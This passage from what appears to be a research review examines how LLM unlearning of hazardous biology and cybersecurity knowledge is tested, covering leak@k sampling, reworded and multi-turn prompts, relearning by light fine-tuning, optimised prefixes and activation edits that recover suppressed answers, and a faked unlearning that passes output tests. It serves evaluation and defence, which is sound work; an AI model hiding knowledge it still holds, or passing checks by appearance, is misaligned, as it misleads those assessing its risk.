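These experiments are small. The larger model has about 600 million parameters, and each fact is a single-word birthplace taught to the model shortly before unlearning. Virology knowledge that a large model learned from thousands of documents may behave differently. Kaleem also had to relax his limit on general damage before NPO produced usable Qwen3 models from all three of its training runs.

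Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, as independent support, because they report a gap of 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. But that figure is evidence of the opposite. It measures loss, and a lower loss means a higher probability, so the models still knew reworded versions of facts they appeared to have forgotten.

Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and built a retrained reference for each. Gradient ascent and NPO raised the loss on those facts far beyond the reference's level, which parallels a score below chance. At the same amount of forgetting, methods designed to restore the model's earlier behavior came about twice as close to the reference.

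Yang and Yeung also faked unlearning by leaving a model's knowledge intact and subtracting a fixed penalty from the scores of the answers it was meant to forget, just before it produced its output. This model passed their main test for leftover knowledge in 28 of 45 cases. The test detects only too little forgetting, so it can't reject a model for appearing to have forgotten too much. Adding tests of whether the model matched the reference caught most of the fakes, but 12 of the 45 still passed every test based on outputs.

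### Is avoidance good enough?

A developer could reply that remaining knowledge doesn't matter if nobody can use it. People planning an attack don't have a list of four options that includes the right answer. If they ask an open question and get a wrong answer, they learn nothing and may waste time on it. Even with the options, they would score at most 33% by using the discard rule, the same as someone who knows one answer in nine and guesses the rest. Deeb and Roger similarly distinguish between how often unlearned information comes out in ordinary use and whether a deliberate attack on the model can recover it.

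This reply is reasonable for a chatbot whose users see only its text, but much weaker for a model whose weights or output probabilities are available. Someone who can list the plausible answers can check whether the model assigns one of them a suspiciously low probability, and the last-rank rule isn't limited to 33% accuracy. Yang and Yeung's fake is an extreme case, since anyone who could remove the penalty would recover the original model.

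Wrong answers can also mislead people who ask harmless questions. Sun and colleagues made a model forget several people, including one born in Rantzau, a village in Germany. When they then asked the WHP+ model where Rantzau was, it placed the village in New York State. Losing only the person's biography would not explain that mistake.

More importantly, a developer who gives this reply is claiming only that the knowledge is hard to extract, no longer that unlearning removed it. Evidence for that claim has to come from attempts to extract the knowledge. A lower multiple-choice score isn't enough, because a fall from 25% to 15% could come from stronger avoidance, more refusals or a bias in the scoring, none of which makes the knowledge harder to extract.

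The passing range for WMDP should have a lower limit as well as an upper one. On the full biology test, where a model without the hazardous knowledge would score about 40%, the lower limit could be well above 25%, and a model that scores 25% would need the same checks as one that scores 15%.

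## Comparing with open-ended questions

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise the correct answer in a list. People who ask a chatbot for help usually have no such list, so they need the model to produce the answer itself. An open-ended test, which shows no options, is closer to that situation, and a model can do better or worse on it than its multiple-choice score suggests.

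### Recognising an answer and writing one

Suppose a test asks which enzyme in flour turns starch into sugar. Many people who could not name it would still pick "amylase" from a list, because they have seen the word near "starch". That link only has to be strong enough to beat three alternatives, whereas writing the answer requires recalling the word unprompted. Recognition should also be easier for an ordinary model, so one that cannot pick the answer should not be able to write it.

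Unlearning can reverse that order, because answering with a letter also requires the model to match the answer to its label and output that label. If a method disrupts only that step, the model will choose the wrong letter but still write "amylase" when asked the open-ended question. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a model unlearned with RMU that picked a wrong option on a WMDP question, then wrote a reply that in their view revealed sensitive information. The reply also named something from the wrong option, so the leak was partial at most.

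Relying on open-ended questions alone can lead to the opposite error, missing knowledge that a model still has. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests to Qwen3.5-4B by 91.4%, but the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The method had mainly taught the model to refuse. As the paper points out, an attacker who had narrowed a problem down to a few candidates could still ask the model to choose between them.

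### Twelve methods under both kinds of test

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, by Fan, Wang and colleagues, provides the broadest comparison. It covers twelve methods, sorted into three families and applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP's biology material as the forget set.

Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. They include NPO; SimNPO, which drops NPO's comparison with the original model; GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set; and two versions of NPO that add protection against later retraining. Representation misalignment methods scramble the model's internal activations. They include RMU, circuit breaking (which the paper calls RR), and two methods that make RMU-style unlearning harder to undo, RMU+LAT and TAR. Rejection-based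 methods train the model to decline to answer hazardous questions. They include ELM, IDK+AP, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that treats a refusal as the preferred answer.

To score written answers, Fan and colleagues used an entailment score. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, reads the reply as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis. It labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The reply "bakers rely on amylase to break down starch" entails "amylase breaks down starch", while "yeast breaks down starch" does not. The score is the share of replies labelled as entailment:

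$$ES = \frac{\text{number of replies that entail the reference answer}}{\text{number of questions}}$$

A low score on the forget set counts as successful unlearning. Fan and colleagues describe the reference both as the original model's response and as the correct answer, but these differ when the original model was wrong.

The comparison came out differently for each family.

| Family | Removal, by multiple choice | Removal, by written answers | General ability in written tasks |
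|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Generally the strongest | Generally the strongest | NPO far below RMU |
| Representation misalignment | RMU level with NPO | RMU can differ widely from NPO | RMU holds up well, TAR much less so |
| Rejection-based | Clearly the weakest | Varies widely, with DPO the best | DPO close to the original model, IDK+AP much worse |

NPO and RMU show why the second and third columns matter. NPO reduced WMDP accuracy to 28% and RMU to 27%, so both had succeeded by the usual criterion. When asked to write an answer to a sample question, the NPO model repeated a fragment of a word, and the RMU model wrote an unrelated sentence. The NPO model also did much worse than the RMU model on two tests of general ability that require written answers, IFEval (following instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

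Fan and colleagues conclude that multiple choice overstates the success of unlearning and hides lost ability. Their results support the second claim better than the first. When they averaged removal and general ability over both kinds of test, representation misalignment generally ranked first, rejection-based methods second and divergence-driven methods last. The family that removed the most knowledge also damaged the model the most. Multiple choice still revealed some of this damage, since MMLU accuracy was 46% for NPO and 60% for RMU, a gap visible in a standard results table. The two methods looked similar only on a group of multiple-choice tests that included TruthfulQA and MathQA as well as MMLU.

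Rejection-based methods look less effective at unlearning when judged by multiple-choice scores than by written answers. DPO's model could still pick many of the right options but seldom gave the right answers in writing. Fan and colleagues suggest that DPO is therefore underrated, but this depends on whether a refusal is enough. It may be enough for a chatbot, but the multiple-choice score is a better indicator of risk when anyone can download the model's weights.

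Their written test was also only partly open-ended. Each prompt began with two worked examples in the style of "C. tiger", which the researchers added to keep the replies within the four options. The model therefore saw the right answer among the options and only had to copy it out. A model that wrote out a random option each time would score about 25%, and one that wrote gibberish would score 0%. So below 25%, a lower entailment score may mean only that fewer replies make sense.

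*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) partly addresses this criticism. It still gives about 25% as the ideal WMDP score, but warns that a low score is not enough to show selective forgetting, because two of the methods it tested brought the score close to 25% but also removed much of the model's MMLU accuracy. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, however, so it would not reveal that a model can no longer write a sensible reply.

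### Asking the same question a hundred times

Most tests of written answers take one reply per question, and build it by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a user who asks again may get a different answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues designed leak@k to measure what *k* attempts would reveal. Each answer *j* gets a score *S*<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 1 for how much it gives away, and the measure is the expected score of the most revealing one:

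$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability *p* independently of the others, this becomes

$$\text{leak@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If 2% of a model's answers leak hazardous knowledge, a single answer will usually look safe, but the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

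In practice, the tester draws more answers than *k* and counts the leaks. If *c* of *n* answers leak, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that a random selection of *k* of them includes a leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question. Four leaks among 200 would give an estimate of 18.7% for *k* = 10. Using all 200 answers makes the estimate steadier than drawing ten once.

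An unlearned model can leak an answer rarely but in full, because only the start of the answer is unlikely. One question in the experiments was about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, a fact that unlearning was supposed to remove. After the pound sign, the first correct digit had a probability of only 0.18. Once the model had produced that digit, each remaining character had a probability between 0.64 and 0.86. These figures are averages over only two leaked answers, but they fit the pattern expected if the model still stores the price.

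The main results are for TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, which has a retrained reference. The table gives leak@k as a percentage, using the entailment score and full randomness. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods. RULE is the team's own method, combined here with GradDiff.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
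| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | 4.9 | 28.8 | 60.2 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues read the rising figures as proof that existing methods only appear to forget. But the retrained model, which never saw the authors in question, reached 62.2%, because in 128 attempts it can guess a novelist's genre or a parent's occupation. On this evidence NPO does leak, since it stays well above the retrained model, while BLUR-NPO and LoUK do not exceed it at any of these three points. RULE, which trains the model against its own most revealing answers, ended far below the retrained model, an overshoot as suspect as a multiple-choice score below chance.

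The simple formula applies to one question at a time, as the retrained model's results also show. If the model had leaked on every question at the average rate of 16.9%, its score after 128 answers would have been practically 100%. Its score was 62.2% because some answers are easy to guess and others almost impossible.

An average over single answers can hide leaks that appear only under random sampling. For NPO, switching from greedy decoding to random sampling raised the average leak rate only from 19.0% to 20.5%. A breakdown with matching totals shows two changes that nearly cancelled out: questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding now leaked 10.7% of the time, while those that had leaked now did so only 62.4% of the time.

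For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that RMU leaks under repeated sampling and NPO does not. Their first measure was multiple-choice accuracy, counting a question as leaked if any of *k* sampled choices was right. RMU's score rose with *k* when sampling was random enough. A pure guesser's would too, because it reaches

$$1 - 0.75^k$$

Random guessing on a four-option question has a 25% chance of producing at least one correct answer in one attempt, 68% in four and 99% in sixteen. A score that rises with the number of attempts, *k*, is therefore evidence of knowledge only if it rises faster than this. NPO's score stayed at 26% for every *k*, so repeated sampling never turned a wrong choice into a right one. Random guessing would have scored higher with repeated attempts, which fits the authors' view that NPO had broken the model's ability to choose at all.

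For the second, more informative measure, the researchers removed the answer options, let the models write freely, and had another language model grade each reply. RMU leaked almost nothing with little randomness, but clearly more with full randomness. NPO's replies showed no leakage, but many were gibberish. One replaced the sensitive words with rows of symbols, and another turned into a request for a product description of a kitchen appliance.

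The free-form result for RMU is cause for concern, but it lacks the comparison that made the TOFU results interpretable. Nobody knows how much the score of a model that never learned the biology would have risen under the same grader. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could provide that baseline.

How much *k* attempts help an attacker depends on whether they can pick out the right answer. If two of 100 different answers are right and the attacker cannot tell which, a 2% leak rate gives them very little. It gives them much more if they can check each candidate, or if the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. Reisizadeh and colleagues reply that in some settings even one leaked answer can be catastrophic. This is convincing for a private address or a password, which is harmful as soon as it appears and easy to test. For a technical fact that appears among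 plausible errors, a tester should also report how often the model's most common answer is right.

### Rewording the question

Doshi and Stickland (2024) asked test questions in other forms before these studies did. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, they tested RMU and LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, using only prompts that an ordinary user could send. They translated the test question, turned it into a poem, replaced its technical terms with everyday words, or put five answered questions from an unrelated subject before it. Their abstract reports more than tenfold increases in accuracy.

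Those increases started from scores as low as 1% to 3%, far below chance, because the models often gave no letter and the researchers counted such replies as wrong. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the replies that named an option. Dividing the overall score by this accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered.

| Model and prompt, WMDP biology | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy when it named an option (%) | Share answered (%) |
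|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with LLMU, standard prompt | 3.0 | 59.4 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B with LLMU, Hindi | 37.4 | 48.6 | 77 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU, standard prompt | 14.6 | 39.1 | 37 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU, five law examples | 27.4 | 35.0 | 78 |

The new prompts mainly got the models to name an option again, and accuracy on the questions they answered fell. Even so, the LLMU model's 48.6% on three-quarters of the test is far above guessing, so it had kept a good deal of knowledge that its 3% score did not reflect. The evidence that RMU left knowledge in place is weaker. Its 35.0% is also above the 25% expected from guessing, but it comes from the most effective of many prompts, and no prompt recovered anything meaningful from RMU on Llama-3-8B.

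### Telling the model to think again

Users can also question an answer they doubt. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) asked unlearned models the biology questions, then let them answer again under one of three conditions. In the first, they told the model when it was wrong and asked for the correct answer. In the second, they also removed the option it had chosen. In the third, they only asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it had been right.

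Each condition has its own chance level. When the tester removes a wrong option, a guesser gets 25% right in the first round and a third of the remaining 75% in the second, for a total of 50%. Pan and Wang use this baseline for the second condition, along with 33% for the second-round questions alone. The first condition needs an adjustment as well, because telling a model that it was wrong gives it information. If *a* is the first-round accuracy and *s* the share of wrong answers that the model changes, random switching would give

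$$a + (1 - a)\,\frac{s}{3}$$

Again, a guesser that always switches reaches 50%. Chance stays at 25% only in the third condition, where the model learns nothing new. The fourth column below gives the formula's result for each model's own rate of switching.

| Model | First answer (%) | After being told of errors (%) | Expected from random switching (%) | After being asked to reconsider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
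| Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 24.9 | 69.7 | 49.6 | 47.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 24.7 | 54.3 | 39.6 | 25.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 39.6 | 29.2 |

The most striking result came from the Llama model unlearned with NPO. It first scored almost exactly 25%, which is complete success by the usual criterion. Asking it to reconsider, without hinting at the answer, raised its score to 47.8%. The model changed its choice on only 26.0% of the questions but gained 22.9 points, so at least 88% of the changes were from a wrong answer to the right one. If it had replaced wrong answers with one of the other three options at random, it would have been right a third of the time.

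One explanation is a strong preference for a single letter. Three of the unlearned models, made by different methods from two original models, had the same first-round accuracy of 24.90%, as they would if each always gave the same letter. Such a preference can hide an intact ranking of the other options. When Pan and Wang removed the model's first choice, the Llama NPO model got 60.3% of the remaining questions right, compared with 33% for random guessing.

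RMU's score after correction, by contrast, is within a point of what random switching would produce on both models. Pan and Wang attribute RMU's stability to rigidity, since the model often ignored the correction. That explains why it rarely switched, but when it did, it was right only slightly more often than a guesser. These tests give little sign of hidden knowledge in RMU models, though they don't rule out knowledge that other methods could reach.

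Rigidity does matter for the other methods. When Pan and Wang strengthened gradient ascent and NPO by raising the learning rate, the models recovered less in the second round but also almost stopped changing their answers. A developer who looked only at recovery would mistake the lower recovery for deeper forgetting.

The study also found a side effect of RMU that a normal MMLU test would not detect. The Llama RMU model's accuracy on MMLU's general-knowledge questions fell from 55.2% to 23.0% after a conversation containing hazardous biology questions, but rose to about 61% after one about sociology. Raising the hazardous subject seems to disrupt the model's answers for the rest of the conversation, so a student who asked one question about viruses might then get nonsensical answers about history.

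Pan and Wang used multiple choice throughout, so their results show that a second attempt can reveal recognition that the first missed, but not whether the models could have written the answers unaided.

### What open-ended tests cost

An open-ended test has no chance-level score, such as 25% on four-option questions, to use as a target. A low score is meaningful only when compared with the score of a model that lacks the knowledge, which for WMDP biology again means a model trained on filtered data. The tester also has to rewrite or drop questions that can't be answered without their options, as with the cloze version of WMDP biology.

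The grader can also be wrong. Reisizadeh and colleagues give a harmless example from TOFU. The right answer was that an author writes mostly historical fiction, but the model replied that she writes mostly fantasy. A measure of shared words scored the reply at 0.8 and a measure of similar meaning scored it at 0.826, because the two sentences differ only in the genre. The entailment score and the language-model judge both correctly gave it zero.

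A judge's grades can overstate leakage. For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues used a judge that graded replies from 1 to 3, with 2 for relevant knowledge that does not directly support the right answer, so a reply can count as a partial leak without giving the answer away. Repeated sampling makes such errors worse, because leak@k keeps only the highest grade. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless reply with an independent 1% chance, it would report a leak on 72% of questions after 128 harmless replies to each. Before trusting a leak@k curve, a tester should have people check a sample of the flagged replies and run the same judge on a model known to lack the knowledge.

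Nonsensical answers are harder to score than wrong ones. Gibberish doesn't entail the correct answer, so a broken model gets a perfect forgetting score, and a fluent but empty reply scores the same as an honest "I don't know". The tester therefore needs to count separately the replies that make sense. It also helps to ask harmless questions on neighbouring subjects in the same format. If a model also writes nonsense about ordinary cell biology, its failure to answer questions about pathogens is weak evidence that it has forgotten them.

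Open-ended tests are also hard for others to check, because correct written answers to hazardous questions may themselves be hazardous and researchers often cannot publish the replies they graded. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests and found all of them weaker on examples of test material and on the conditions used to draw out the model's abilities, which are the details a reader most needs for an open-ended test.

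Even a perfectly graded answer shows only that the model can state a fact. A baker who can name amylase may still be unable to rescue a failing dough, which takes diagnosis, judgement and a sequence of steps that depend on each other. Similarly, a model that answers WMDP questions correctly, in any format, may still be unable to help with a weapon.

### What developers now rely on

Developers deciding whether a model is safe to release have largely moved towards testing practical skills. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the tests in model cards from around the time of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. WMDP was one of the three most common public benchmarks for biological risk, but models already scored near the top on all of them except VCT, which tests practical troubleshooting in virology. Epoch AI adds that even benchmarks of laboratory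 skills leave out much of the complexity of real work, so it is unclear what a high score implies about risk.

More recent decisions depend on what a person could do with the model's help. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, urges Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants and develop new tests of the expert threshold. The newest automated test of that threshold known to the reviewers was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026. OpenAI (2026) also classifies GPT-6 Astra by capability level and calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level in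 cybersecurity.

Evaluators still use question-based tests. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, examined two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's fixed sets of expert-level questions. It also did well on agentic tasks, but SecureBio found those results less conclusive. Agentic tasks are harder to score than fixed questions, though they are more directly relevant to judging a model's risk.

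A benchmark on which strong models score near 100% can no longer rank those models, but it can still be useful for unlearning. Scores that start so high can drop a long way, so lost knowledge should be easy to see. Such a benchmark cannot settle a release decision, though. A developer who claims that unlearning made a model safe would have to repeat the task-based tests on the unlearned model, and in those tests too, a poor result could come from refusals or general damage as well as from missing knowledge.

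## Checking whether light training brings the knowledge back

None of the tests so far change the model's weights. In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little further and then asks the questions again. If the training material doesn't contain the answers, a model that lacks them should still lack them afterwards, but one that only suppresses them may start giving them again, because the training can undo the suppression.

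Suppose a baker says she has forgotten all her recipes. If she can make rye bread after a week of lessons in icing cakes, she had not forgotten how, because the lessons didn't teach her that. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes light training as a way to make the model "try" to answer, so it can expose knowledge hidden by refusals or deliberate underperformance.

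The result is harder to interpret if the tester trains on the forget set itself, because any model will eventually learn that material. The only evidence then is how quickly the score rises, and Deeb and Roger point out that nobody knows how fast it must rise to show that the knowledge was hidden rather than absent.

### From 29.9% back to 62.4%

The best-known result comes from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and concerns the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. According to the paper's table, training on just five forget-set samples raised the score to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning, and training on ten retain-set samples raised it to 61.6%. Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4% figure but say that the five samples came from the retain set.

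The mix-up matters because the forget set contains the answers. But the rise from 29.9% to 62.4% means about 414 more correct answers, and the model cannot have learned that many from five forget-set samples, each the abstract of one paper.

Łucki and colleagues also tested NPO and, for comparison, a model trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions.

| Method | Biology score (%) | After ten retain-set samples (%) |
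|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 |

The refusal-trained model scored closest to 25%, although learning to refuse isn't thought to remove knowledge. After light training, the RMU model recovered even more than the refusal-trained model. The NPO model was the most resistant to recovery, but it had also lost more general ability than the RMU model, so its lower score may partly reflect that damage. All three models recovered fully after training on 1,000 retain-set samples.

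### Training on some facts and testing on others

A retain set may still overlap with the test questions, so Deeb and Roger designed a stricter test. They collected facts that don't help in guessing one another, unlearned all of them, retrained the model on four-fifths and tested it on the remaining fifth. The retraining facts went through the same unlearning as the test facts, so retraining on them should undo any general suppression of knowledge the model still has.

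To get independent facts, the researchers cut WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785, removing those that tested skills or seemed to share a fact with another question. They used plain statements of the facts for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

Their measure of recovery compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

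$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

They tested RMU, training on wrong answers, and a form of gradient ascent with a retain loss. For facts learned in ordinary pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%. On a set of historical dates, most of the dates were still recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to push retain accuracy down to 25%.

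The 88% recovery rate overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that only guesses would also have a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 60% after retraining, a guesser's score of 25% gives a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the original model's margin over guessing. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) instead reports the rise in accuracy during retraining. This measure can also overstate recovery, because a model that starts below chance can gain several points just by going back to guessing.

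Invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model shortly before unlearning, were harder to recover. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Recently taught facts may be easier to remove, so tests on fictitious people could make a method look more effective than it is. Test design also affected the result. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the facts for those two methods as well, but this changed once Deeb and Roger fixed the names.

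### Later methods on the same design

Sondej and Yang offer an explanation for why training on other facts brings unlearned knowledge back. When they unlearned the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the same update weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Unlearning had damaged something that both facts depend on, and training on any fact that shares it can repair the damage. In 50 runs, further training could generally reverse only the unlearning that took place after the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Deeb and Roger had allowed a much larger loss of general ability. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), removes the shared part from each update.

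Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, make a similar argument mathematically. They divide a model's activations into directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. Under a simplified linear model of training, the share of unlearning that *T* steps of retraining reverse along direction *k* is about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

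where σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. Existing methods mostly change the few directions with high variance, which many texts share, and retraining reverses those changes fastest. Their own method, MCU (minor component unlearning), removes these directions before calculating the forget loss, so that unlearning acts on the others.

The table shows their biology results for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% on the biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning. MLP breaking scrambles the outputs of the layers' feed-forward parts, where models seem to store most of their facts.

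| Method | After unlearning (%) | After retraining on other facts (%) | MMLU after unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 27.9 | 47.6 | 63.7 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

A developer who chose the RMU version with accuracy closest to 25% would pick plain RMU, which recovered the most knowledge after light training. The version furthest from 25%, at 32.2%, recovered the least.

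The last row improves on the 2024 results, because the score stayed near chance and the model lost almost no general ability. The best cybersecurity result was similar, with a rise from 25.9% to 31.6% for a model that had originally scored 57.6%. But the outcome can depend on the settings. The biology score after retraining was 36.7% when MCU removed two directions and 24.3% when it removed four. The tests are also small. Xiao and colleagues filtered the questions in the same way as Sondej and Yang, who kept 144 on biology, and a fifth of those is only 29. Sondej and Yang add that removing a whole hazardous field would mean unlearning orders of magnitude more facts.

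### Which material brings knowledge back

A model may recover forgotten knowledge after training on one kind of text but not another. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some of TOFU's fictitious authors. They then trained it either on other questions about those authors, such as where they were born, or on questions asking for the full names of different authors. When the names had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors restored none of them. The questions about different authors' names restored them quickly, so similar sentences mattered more than a shared subject.

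They also rechecked an earlier finding that training on related text restores the most knowledge. The related texts had come in larger sets, so the models had trained on them for longer. With equal training, most of the advantage disappeared. On a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter. The filler contains no facts about the books, so the answers must have come from the model.

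A developer should try light training on several kinds of text, including some in the same format as the test questions, before reporting that the knowledge did not come back.

### Models with nothing to recover

O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between suppressed and absent knowledge. They trained their circuit-broken and filtered models further on WikiText, which has little to do with hazardous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The circuit-broken models therefore still had the knowledge, even though they had scored lower than the filtered models on the robust questions before this training.

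They also trained the models on the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The forget set includes papers that the test questions came from, so a model that never had the knowledge can learn it from them. A rise in accuracy would therefore not show that the knowledge had been hidden in the model. The experiment instead measures how much training it takes to put the knowledge into a model that lacks it.

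The resistance had a limit. When the researchers combined this training with their open-book test, none of the safeguards held.

### Could the test be teaching the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that a recovery test may itself teach the model the answers. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly, although it could not have known anything about them. Many TOFU questions contain clues to their answers, so the training probably made the model better at spotting those clues.

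O'Brien and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false. They hoped this would make the hazardous knowledge even harder to acquire, but the models' scores on hazardous biology often rose. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect that the biology-related text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

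Feng and colleagues extend the objection to prompts. Łucki and colleagues' optimised prefix, which raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%, was a string of 100 tokens. The vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can hold

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The answer to a four-option question takes two bits. For 55% of about 1,300 questions, that comes to

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

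In principle, then, the string is long enough to hold the answers. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 55%, and storing that 40% takes only 1,040 bits.

The string has room for the answers, but that is not evidence that it contains them. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, so the search did not use the other answers directly. However, it also used the original model, which can answer many of the other questions, and some information could have entered the string that way. To show that this is possible, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on the test's answers and used it to optimise a string on seven questions. The string raised the score of a copy of the model without that training from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a prompt can raise a score without undoing any unlearning, though the string may have helped the model use knowledge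 it already had rather than supplied the answers.

The objection is weakest when the training text is unrelated to the subject, because WikiText and meaningless filler can't contain hundreds of answers about viruses or Harry Potter. Łucki and colleagues also raised the RMU model's accuracy to 54.6% by altering its activations, without any training or use of the original model. Training on unrelated text could still improve a model's test-taking skill or repair general damage, so a tester needs controls.

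### Controls for a recovery test

The most important control is a never-taught model given exactly the same further training. Any rise in its score comes from the training or the test. Write *A* for accuracy after this training. The share of knowledge recovered is then roughly

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never taught}}}$$

If the unlearned model scores 50%, the original 60% and the never-taught model 40%, *R* is 50%, while Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is 83%. For biology, the public models from O'Brien and colleagues include both the original and a close substitute for the never-taught one.

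Deeb and Roger ran this control for their invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them reached at most 31.2% after retraining. This is six points above chance, but it is the highest score from several attempts on a small test. Testers often report the best score at any point in training, which is reasonable for finding hidden knowledge as long as they do the same for the never-taught model.

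To check that the test can detect hidden knowledge, a tester also needs a model known to retain some. Deeb and Roger made one by teaching the birthdays to one half of the model's layers and then unlearning them with only the other half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Relearning can also reveal knowledge that other tests miss, as it did in Kaleem's RMU model, where linear probes detected almost nothing.

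General ability also needs to be measured before and after the training. A 2026 forum study trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems. The RMU version's score on WMDP biology rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly, which looks like hidden knowledge returning. A version unlearned with GradDiff rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score also rose from 24.9% to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged that model so badly that it was guessing on everything, and the training may only have repaired that general damage. This result doesn't show that unlearning had specifically suppressed the biology, although the answers the model regained are just as dangerous.

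Feng and colleagues recommend that testers also declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add. This is sensible, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that amount. Comparing with a never-taught model is more practical because it directly measures the effect on the score.

### Reading the recovered answers

The same forum study examined what the models wrote when their choice changed, mainly for RMU and a variant of it, after restoring their scores by altering their activations rather than by training. Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, meaning that the model's explanation supported the correct option. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the choice, failed to support it or made no sense.

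On questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations looked genuine. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearned models themselves. The share was 13 to 23 points lower for recovered answers, though the samples were small. An even smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, but the grader knew which model had written each answer.

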